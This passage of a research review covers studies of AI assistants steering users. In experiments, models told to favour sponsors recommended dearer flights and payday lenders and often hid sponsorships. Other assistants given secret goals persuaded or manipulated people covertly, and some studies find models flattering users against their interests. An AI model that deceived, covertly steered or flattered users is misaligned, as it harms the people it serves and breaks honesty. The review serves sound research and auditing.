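Some of Joshi and colleagues' labels seem too harsh. When a user asked about lab results, ChatGPT offered to interpret the report if the user shared it, and suggested leaving out their name and ID number. The researchers classify this as "Safety Blackmail", a pattern in which a service exploits people's distress to get more data. But it is hard to see what a helpful assistant should have done differently. They also count it as a dark pattern when ChatGPT and Claude ask for room dimensions after a question about furniture, though they accept that such questions can be useful.

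This happens partly because they define dark patterns from the user's perspective, whether or not anyone intended them. They acknowledge that a language model can produce a misleading reply that no designer chose. They also point out that different platforms have different patterns, which suggests that companies' choices matter even when nobody chose the particular words. That seems right, and it fits the earlier argument that a company can be reckless without planning a trick. But it means the 37 patterns are a list of things to look for, and researchers would need other methods to measure how common each one is. Some have done this for companion apps that plead with users who say goodbye.

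### When the operator prefers the dearer flight

An operator that earns commissions can tell an assistant which products to favour. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models respond to such an instruction. The models included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, which are much more recent than those in DarkBench, though newer versions have appeared since.

Each model played a travel assistant that had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsoring airline's flight cost nearly twice as much as the other. The model's standing instructions encouraged it to favour sponsoring airlines but left the decision to the model. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, and chose the sponsoring airlines at random each time so that bias towards particular brands wouldn't distort the results.

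Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Two other wordings of the instruction made no significant difference. Models recommended the more expensive flight more often to people who seemed well off (64% on average) than to people who seemed poor (49%), although richer travellers also gained nothing by paying double.

Wu and colleagues then told the models how much money the user had and what commission the operator would earn, and fitted this formula to the recommendations:

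chance of recommending the sponsored flight = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

s = α − β × (extra cost ÷ user's wealth) + γ × commission

Here α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β is how much the cost to the user affects its recommendation, and γ is how much the operator's income affects it. The users' wealth ranged from $400 to $200,000, so an extra $300 for the sponsored flight would be three quarters of the poorest user's money but 0.15% of the richest user's. The commission was 1%, 10% or 20%, which on a $700 ticket would be $7, $70 or $140.

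Most models had a strong general inclination and adjusted somewhat to the user's wealth. They responded less consistently to the size of the commission. An assistant that was trying to make money for its operator should have recommended the sponsored flight more often for a $140 commission than for a $7 one, so most of these models seem to have been following the suggestion rather than pursuing profit. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that already recommends the sponsored flight nearly every time has little room to increase. Even when users could afford only the cheaper flight, models recommended the more expensive one 21% of the time on average.

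In another test, users asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The researchers' AI judge found no false statements about either flight. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, on average they left out its price 21% of the time and failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time.

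The final tests, which concerned services, encouraged models to promote a sponsor when this was necessary for the user's benefit. When the user asked for help with a maths problem, all the models solved it, but some also advertised a study service that the user no longer needed. Grok 4.1 Fast did this in 47% of replies, and the GPT models never did. When the user was in financial trouble and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans, every model tested except Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them at least 60% of the time.

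| Model | Recommended the dearer flight | Hid the sponsorship when suggesting another flight | Recommended a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | At least 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 61–76% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | At least 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | At least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

The ranges cover different types of user and reasoning settings. Claude 4.5 Opus was the most reluctant of these five models to recommend the more expensive flight or a payday lender, but it was the worst at disclosing sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast showed the opposite pattern for flights. A single score for "sponsored steering" would hide these differences, and a company that chose a model by its recommendations alone could end up with one that rarely discloses sponsorship to customers.

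The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, so their results are about what would happen if an operator did the same, and aren't evidence that any company does. Still, they mean that a travel company can't assume a model's training will protect its customers. Wu and colleagues used only written instructions, so we can learn little from their results about other ways of steering. A company could instead train a model to favour sponsors, which might get past the reluctance that some models showed.

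It is also difficult to say why the models complied, because two of them did not simply obey instructions. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only in the customer's interest, they recommended the sponsored flight more often than before in nearly every case, often more than 90% of the time. Most other models did shift towards the customer when told to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) re-examined the flight test on twelve models and also looked at what users can do to avoid the steering.

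### Advertising arrives in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that ChatGPT would carry adverts, and on 9 February it began showing them in the United States. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says they appear to logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. Subscribers to Plus, Pro and the business and education plans don't see them. People on the free plan can turn adverts off if they accept fewer messages a day.

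*First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) described a modest early advert format, a sponsored link with small graphics at the bottom of the chat, and compared it to how Google started 25 years earlier. Battelle expected the format to become far more sophisticated and noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats and ways of buying adverts.

OpenAI has since done some of this. At launch, it matched adverts to the conversation and put the most relevant one first. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that by October a custom language model was working out what the user wanted from several turns of conversation, running an auction among advertisers and placing the adverts. The same month, OpenAI confirmed that it was testing a new advert format shown while ChatGPT processes a prompt (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new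 ads*). If OpenAI earns money from these adverts, it could profit from slower answers, but this incentive is not evidence that it has slowed any answers down.

In February, OpenAI promised not to place adverts near conversations about health, mental health or politics. According to Southern (2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*), OpenAI allowed some health and finance adverts by August and had changed its advertising rules four times since March.

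Descriptions of advert targeting in ChatGPT differ on whether OpenAI uses people's past chats, mostly because they cover different users. OpenAI has stated since 9 February 2026 that it selects adverts for logged-in users in the United States by the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with adverts. If users switch personalisation off, OpenAI uses no information from beyond the current conversation, according to *Ads in ChatGPT*, its help page for advertisers. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Have Begun Showing Up For Logged-Out Users* reports that adverts later began to reach people who weren't logged in. OpenAI has no chat history for these people, so their adverts depend only on the current question, according to The Keyword.

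It is less clear whether the American rules on past chats apply in other countries. OpenAI announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March, and by 11 August it had launched adverts in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Its announcements of these launches neither confirm that the American rules apply everywhere nor set out separate ones. In every country, OpenAI promises that advertisers won't see anyone's conversations and will get only totals, such as the number of clicks.

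### Who sees the adverts

The largest independent study of these adverts is an audit that Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published on 5 August 2026. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that they created 91 sock puppets, fake accounts that behave like real users, to represent people of different incomes and ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood demographics. The accounts held more than 127,000 conversations using 335 prompts and received 3,602 adverts from 191 advertisers. Three of the researchers later discussed the audit for the Brookings Institution in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026).

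Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get adverts. For every extra $1,000 in median household income, the odds of getting one fell by 2%. Over a difference of $50,000, that compounds to a fall of about 64% (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). For example, if an account in the poorer neighbourhood saw an advert in 4% of its conversations, an account in the richer neighbourhood would see one in about 1.5%.

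The auditors found no significant relationship with race, but they caution that their sample was too small to rule one out. They can't explain the pattern for income. OpenAI's software may favour poorer users, advertisers may be targeting them, or the accounts may have had different kinds of conversation. Every account was on a plan with adverts, so the pattern can't simply reflect richer people paying to avoid adverts.

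Auditors of other platforms can separate some of these explanations by buying two adverts, giving both the same target audience and comparing who sees each one. Because the targeting is identical, any difference must come from the platform or from how users respond to the content. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) builds on this method. An auditor could do the same on ChatGPT by becoming an advertiser, whereas the sock puppets could observe only what users see.

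Fake accounts also may not behave like the people they stand for. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes letting language models operate the accounts, playing characters taken from survey data. The model may play a character badly, but researchers can compare results for the same character under different conditions, so much of the error cancels out. This helps them study what the platform changes, but it doesn't help much with estimating how many adverts a typical person sees.

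How often adverts appear depends heavily on the prompts. The sock puppets received fewer than three adverts per hundred conversations. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports a count by SE Ranking, a search marketing company, in which about a quarter of 50,006 prompts about things people might buy produced adverts. One in seven of those adverts was for the wrong topic. *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) gives a still higher figure for gaming conversations among American desktop users. These figures could all be accurate, since most people who ask about a console are closer to buying something than people who ask about a poem. Google's AI answers also carry adverts, which cluster in clothing and electronics, according to *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026).

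### Do the adverts change the answers?

OpenAI promises that adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers and are always labelled and visually separate. In the audit, Lurie and colleagues found that the adverts were clearly separate from the text of the reply, as promised, and mostly promoted companies rather than particular products. The assistant in the flight experiment, by contrast, promoted the sponsor within its advice.

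Showing adverts separately from replies doesn't prove that the replies are independent of them, though. A reply could favour an advertiser's brand even with the labelled advert placed underneath. OpenAI reported in March that adverts had had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, but this isn't strong evidence of independence, because people wouldn't lose trust over an influence they hadn't noticed.

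The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that users can't check the promise without access to OpenAI's training data or methods. That is true of individual users, but I think auditors could check part of it. They could ask the same shopping questions from accounts with and without adverts and count how often the replies mention advertisers. If a brand came up in 30% of replies to accounts without adverts and 33% of replies to accounts with them, about 3,800 replies to each kind of account would usually be enough to detect the difference. The sock puppets have already held more than thirty times that many conversations.

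Such a test would catch a company that steered only the users who see adverts, but not one that gave everybody a single model trained to favour advertisers, because both kinds of account would then get the same biased replies. Auditors could look for changes in an assistant's replies after a brand starts advertising, but the brand may also be getting more press coverage at that time, which could make the assistant mention it more often even without any bias towards advertisers. Finding out what OpenAI rewarded in training would require records like those that revealed Facebook's point values.

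Auditing is harder when the assistant does the shopping. A user who delegates a purchase may never see the alternatives, and an audit that counts adverts would miss any commission on the sale. Wu and colleagues could choose the sponsoring airline at random because they controlled the assistant's instructions. Outsiders can only give a shopping agent the same list many times and see which sellers it chooses most often, and those choices may reflect the sellers' quality rather than a hidden incentive.

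## Experiments with assistants that have a hidden aim

An audit can show what an assistant recommends, but not whether people take the advice. To find out, researchers give an assistant a secret goal, let people talk to it, and compare them with people whose assistant has no such goal. Because the researchers write the goal, they know the hidden incentive, which outsiders can rarely establish for a commercial product. As with the flight experiment, the results don't show what deployed assistants do.

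### An assistant with books to sell

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Software secretly selected a random fifth of the books they saw to be sponsored, so if the promotion had no effect, about 20% of participants would choose a sponsored book.

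Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to an assistant that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the mildest of the assistant's four versions, it showed the sponsored book first and described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers told it to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another the researchers also told the assistant to hide what it was doing.

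Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the average share of those books that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Participants could also swap their book for $1, and they made this choice again after the researchers fully explained the experiment. The last column gives the change in the share who kept the book.

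| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in keeping the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Assistant, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

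Placement alone had little effect. Both the result for the search page and the 4.4-point difference between the search page and the assistant that only showed sponsored books first could be due to chance. Replacing a search page with a conversation doesn't steer people much by itself, but sponsored choices more than doubled when the assistant was told to persuade people. The five models did not differ significantly. Wu and colleagues found large differences between models in their flight experiment, but their instructions left the decision to the model.

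The assistant praised sponsored books lavishly in nearly every conversation, and often explained why they suited the particular reader. It also undersold the other books by adding caveats or describing them so flatly that they sounded unappealing. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of these caveats and flat descriptions. The tactics may not have caused those choices, because the assistant decided when to use them and may have used them more on receptive people. The assistant often made plausible claims about a book's reception that the catalogue didn't support, but it rarely contradicted the catalogue, so an auditor who looked only for provable falsehoods would miss most of the steering.

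### What concealment costs

Hiding the sales pitch reduced its effect by about 60%. Compared with the assistant that only showed sponsored books first, the unrestrained persuader raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 percentage points and the concealed one by 14. The concealed persuader wrote 29 more words about sponsored books than about the others, compared with 67 more for the unrestrained one, and it made fewer personal appeals. When Salvi and colleagues adjusted for such differences in tactics and style, the difference in sponsored choices nearly disappeared. They tested the two versions about three weeks apart, but this is unlikely to explain a 20-point difference.

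Salvi and colleagues consider the concealed version the most worrying for misuse because so few people spotted it. But only 22% of people who used the unrestrained version reported any bias, against 15% for the concealed one. If shoppers who noticed the bias were as likely to be steered as those who didn't, the unrestrained assistant steered about 27 of every 100 shoppers without their noticing, and the concealed one about 12. A seller that cared only about short-term sales would have little reason to choose the concealed version, though one that worried about journalists and regulators might.

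The labels and warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which could be chance. Perhaps people understood that a book was sponsored without realising that the label should also make them doubt the assistant's enthusiasm. People do care how advertising appears when researchers ask them directly. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed annotators pairs of answers that differed only in where an advert appeared. Annotators tended to prefer positions where the advert was harder to notice, and a "Sponsored" label shifted their preference towards the end of the answer. But the book experiment suggests that these opinions about layout are a poor guide to what people do when an assistant is trying to persuade them.

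Between 30% and 39% of people kept their book instead of taking the dollar, with no significant difference between versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistant created genuine conviction about the choices it had steered people into, but that seems too strong. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, so if roughly two thirds of people preferred $1, most of them can't have cared much which book they got. Learning about the sponsorship then led about one in seven of those who had kept their book to give it up. This average includes people who had picked an ordinary book, so regret may have been more common among those who were steered. Offering people a different book in exchange would have been more informative, because someone can prefer a sponsored novel to a dollar and still wish they had chosen another novel.

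### Advice on money, health and feelings

Bad advice about which novel to choose does little harm, so other researchers have studied choices where it would matter more. Because letting participants come to harm would be unethical, they used made-up choices.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people scenarios about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that might not exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low starting price but an expensive subscription. The harmful responses to emotional problems were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after at least ten turns of conversation with GPT-4o.

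A neutral assistant tried to help. A manipulative version secretly earned 100 points for steering the person to a chosen harmful option, 50 for either of the other two and none for the good one. Another manipulative version had the same goal and a list of tactics from the psychological literature, such as guilt trips and false urgency. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with 13% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, the rate was about 60% with the manipulative assistants. For the neutral assistant, the paper's summary gives 36% and its results section gives 28%, both much lower than the rate with the manipulative assistants.

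The list of tactics therefore added little, and it may have made the assistant's hidden aim easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 29% of participants who used the assistant with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted, compared with 13% of those who used the manipulative assistant without it. Each group had only about 40 people, so this difference is uncertain.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to cause harm. However, even the simpler manipulative assistant had instructions to consider how each user's personality made them vulnerable, and a commission on sales would not by itself come with such instructions. Participants also played the part of an imaginary customer, the products had no brand names, and nobody had money at risk.

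Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much larger test, with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. They then either talked to the model or turned over a set of cards, and gave their view again. The model had a secret goal of moving them in one direction. In one version it was instructed not to deceive anyone, and in another to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear. The table gives the share of people who changed sides among those who started on the side opposite the model's goal, calculated from the study's counts.

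| Topic | Cards | Secret goal, told not to deceive | Secret goal, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The cards were also one-sided, so the figures measure what a conversation adds to biased reading material, not the full effect of biased advice. In finance, the conversation added a great deal. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking to the model may have helped people engage with the technical details, an explanation that need not involve manipulation. In health, the model told not to deceive did no better than the cards. Participants found the model repetitive on this topic, and the cards were written as reviews by other users, which may have made them unusually convincing.

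Telling the model to manipulate made a clear difference to these switches only in health. On public policy, it raised the share of replies with a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but hardly changed how many people switched. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, and attacks on other groups with more. The tactic counts are rough, because the software that identified the tactics agreed with human judges on only 57% of a set of difficult cases. Still, both this study and Sabour and colleagues' suggest that removing the tactics from an assistant's instructions would achieve little if the goal remained.

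Changes of mind did not always lead to action. In the finance task, 60–62% of people staked a small bonus on their chosen investment after talking to the model, compared with 52% after reading the cards. The model had no detectable effect on donations to a political cause or spending on the supplements. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a test on Americans may not predict what happens elsewhere.

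### Suggestions while people write

An assistant can also promote an opinion by finishing people's sentences. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as people who wrote alone to produce a paragraph that agreed with it. They also moved towards the assistant's opinion in a survey afterwards, when it was no longer suggesting anything. This suggests that they did not accept its suggestions only because doing so was less work than typing.

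The same group repeated this on more contentious subjects in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024). In two experiments with 2,582 people, participants' writing and later survey answers again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias. The subjects included the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which covered the published version in March 2026. In PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the lead author said that people already see such suggestions in Gmail, Google Docs and social media.

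These assistants changed people's opinions without answering objections, so argument can't be the only way an assistant does this. Perhaps people infer their opinions partly from what they have just written. However, all participants had to write about the chosen subject and took the survey soon afterwards. Someone who uses autocomplete mainly to arrange meetings would give the same assistant far fewer chances to influence their opinions.

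### How persuasive current models are

An assistant's hidden aim matters more because models are better than human experts at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. On policy questions, the models moved people's agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Laypeople moved it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The debaters chose the issues, had time to prepare and earned more if they did well. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect as large as the models' average.

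The models' advantage came mostly from how much they wrote. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The models then did no better than debaters who had received eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. People also had trouble telling true claims from false ones, and found both about equally persuasive.

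Models can also persuade people to give away small amounts of money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity.

In these conversations, the partner argued its case openly for a median of 14 minutes, although nobody told participants whether it was a person or a machine. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on a new donation was undetectable after about four and a half months. An assistant with a hidden aim would also have less opportunity to persuade, because it can't make 37 claims about tax policy when the user has asked for something unrelated, such as a recipe.

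### Eight weeks of covert argument

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed at once. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a more discreet assistant could change political opinions in ordinary use.

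The researchers built an assistant with the usual features, including web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. The researchers told it to do so only where the subject fitted naturally, and at most once in a relevant conversation. The other two groups had the ordinary assistant. At the end, users in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

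The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (SD). In a ballot on the question, that would have changed about 1 vote in 100, though the margin of error for this estimate includes zero. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 SD, or 21 votes in 100.

One reason is that the covert assistant seldom had a chance to discuss basic income. Velez and colleagues chose the topic because it touches on jobs, money and AI, and because few people have firm views on it. They also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Yet after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested financial topics on the home page. By the end the share had risen to 60%, but basic income had come up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

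Rarity explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised the chance of encountering the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from people who encountered the argument only because they were in that group, it was about twice as large for them as for the group as a whole (0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067). The table lists this estimate beside one for people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last day before the final survey.

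| Form of persuasion | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|
| Covert, everyone in the group | 0.034 SD |
| Covert, people who encountered the argument | 0.068 SD |
| Covert, people who encountered it, with an opening in the last day | 0.14 SD |
| One open conversation | 0.36 SD |

The 0.14 SD figure is uncertain, because people who discuss the economy the day before a survey may differ from others. But it fits the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect straight afterwards, when it was largest, whereas many of the covert arguments were days or weeks old by the time of the survey. Length probably explains much of the remaining gap, since the covert assistant typically spent 54 words on basic income in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

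An earlier test with the same users suggests that hiding the aim was not the main limit on the assistant's influence. In the third week, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which described it favourably to some and in a balanced way to others. The favourable description moved opinion by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later. The assistant did not disclose its aim in this test either, but the whole conversation was about the subject it slanted.

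Users partly noticed the covert arguments about basic income. Compared with users of the ordinary assistant, they were somewhat more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them (0.12–0.13 SD), and somewhat less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD). Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial cost that would discourage companies. The cost seems small, since people used the assistant about as much as before and trusted it no less. But the participants were paid to use it, and a real customer could switch to a competitor.

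### Why the results differ

The experiments with books and basic income are easier to compare if both count how many people in 100 an assistant moved to the choice it was promoting:

| Choice | Assistant free to push | Assistant discreet about it |
|---|---|---|
| Which e-book to take | 34 | 14 |
| Whether to support a basic income | 21 | 1 |

The comparison is loose, because the studies used different models and people, and choosing a book is different from voting. Still, it suggests that political opinions are only modestly harder to move than tastes in novels when the assistant is free to push, and much harder when it has to be discreet.

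Opportunity probably explains most of this. Everybody in the book experiment had come to choose a book, so the assistant could promote one without changing the subject. Assistants get few such openings for politics, even near an election. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of Claude conversations in the United States in the last week of September 2026. About one in 200 concerned elections or voting, and only one in 10,000 asked for advice on how to vote. Commercial steering is therefore a more immediate concern than political steering, because an assistant with a hidden commission gets an opening every time somebody asks what to buy.

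The effect of a sales pitch also needs to last only until the purchase, which for a book might come two minutes later, while the effect of political persuasion has to last until people vote. An assistant that people use for years could repeat its argument, but it is unclear how much this would help. The weekly surveys in the basic income experiment showed no sign of a growing effect, and people who were likely to give the assistant more openings to raise the subject heard the argument more often but were no more persuaded. Users encountered the subject only two or three times on average, so the experiment can't show what would happen if an assistant brought up its view every day.

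Strong opinions make people harder to persuade, but these experiments hardly tested them. Participants were unlikely to have strong opinions about an invented investment fund or an unbranded fitness tracker. Velez and colleagues deliberately chose an issue on which opinions were weak, and the debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' study chose the issues they thought they could win. On those issues, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to a model, so existing disagreement was less of a barrier than one might expect. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarised issues or in a prominent election, which seems likely.

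The experiments also differ in whether anyone told the assistant to steer users. A biased system can shift people's judgements even if it has no goal. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. The AI gave no arguments, but participants changed their answer in 33% of the cases where it disagreed with them, and using it made their own judgements more biased. An assistant that picked up a preference for one brand from its training data might influence shoppers in the same way, without its maker intending or even noticing it.

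Training on sales or ratings could produce a stronger effect than instructions. A model following instructions uses the sales talk it produces most readily, including appeals to fear and guilt that may put people off. Training would reinforce whatever worked, and might teach an assistant which customers to leave alone, much as the assistant in Williams and colleagues' simulations learned to indulge only the users who would reward it. El and Zou trained models to sell, but to simulated customers. The experiments with real shoppers used written instructions, so they may understate what an assistant could learn from millions of actual purchases.

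## Studies of flattery, attachment and heavy use

An assistant can affect people even if no one instructs it to sell or persuade. Training on users' approval can make it flattering, and the makers of companion apps profit when users grow attached. Researchers have asked whether the traits that bring people back to an assistant also harm them. They can randomly assign people to a flattering or a candid assistant, so the evidence on flattery is fairly strong. The evidence on attachment and heavy use is weaker, because people mostly decide how much to use a chatbot.

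### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models side with the user. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be at fault, but the models affirmed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

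The researchers then ran three experiments on how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels from the forum, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, each participant discussed a conflict from their own life for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after endorsement than after criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

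| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about them, but a one-point shift after a single chat is still large. Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author made a detectable difference to these two outcomes. In messages to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of participants who had been endorsed apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had been criticised.

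Participants rated the replies that took their side 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in the first and third experiments their stated likelihood of returning with similar questions was 13% higher. A company that chose between the two chatbots by satisfaction or expected return visits would therefore keep the one that left people less willing to apologise.

It is less clear how much of the difference came from flattery. The comparison chatbot disapproved of what participants had done, so it may have made them more apologetic than they would have been without advice. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, and they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. They also could not check who was right in the participants' own conflicts, so some participants may have had good reason to become surer of themselves, and others little reason to apologise.

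The lack of a neutral baseline probably matters. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering assistant with a neutral one in a single conversation about a conflict. Among 1,099 people, flattery did not make them blame the other person more or make them less inclined to consider that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the results don't contradict each other, but criticism may account for a good part of the gap in the earlier experiments.

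### Bias in the user's favour

People are bad at noticing bias in favour of their own views. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. Participants saw chatbots that validated their views as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. Short conversations with a validating chatbot made people more extreme and more certain in their views, and conversations with a challenging one had the opposite effect.

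Rathje and colleagues traced the change in people's views mainly to the chatbot's one-sided facts, and their enjoyment mainly to its validation. If they are right, a company could present the facts more evenly and keep much of what people enjoy. This may be difficult in practice, since the models that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained to sound warmer also became less accurate.

Users also can't see what the assistant would have said about somebody else in their position. For *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 forum posts, first as a story about a narrator for the model to judge, and then as a message from the user. When the models had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, they withheld that judgement from the user in 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46% (Llama 3.3) of cases. Changes in the other direction were much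 rarer.

Some of this may be ordinary tact, and only the first version came with an instruction to assess the behaviour. Another comparison avoids that problem because every message came from the user. The researchers told the models that the user had recently felt lonely, distressed, happy or in some other mood. Most models withheld more criticism as a result, and loneliness and distress had the largest effects. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of withholding criticism rose by 17 to 25 percentage points.

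The models often did this by avoiding a verdict rather than praising the user. That may be kind to someone in distress, but an assistant that remembers its users' moods could give its least candid advice to people who have nobody else to ask.

### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the longest randomised test of flattery described here. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no assistant. People with an assistant had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, because uncritical support could do the most damage there.

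People with the flattering version became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. They also rated their satisfaction with their social interactions lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. This difference of 0.20 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people.

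The most likely explanation is that the assistant changed what people compared their friends and family with. People in the neutral group felt better understood by friends and family than by the assistant, with a gap of 0.56 points. In the flattering group the gap was only 0.13 points, although people did not feel significantly less understood by their friends and family. A smaller gap was associated with lower satisfaction. But the researchers did not vary the gap independently, so something else about the conversations could have reduced people's satisfaction.

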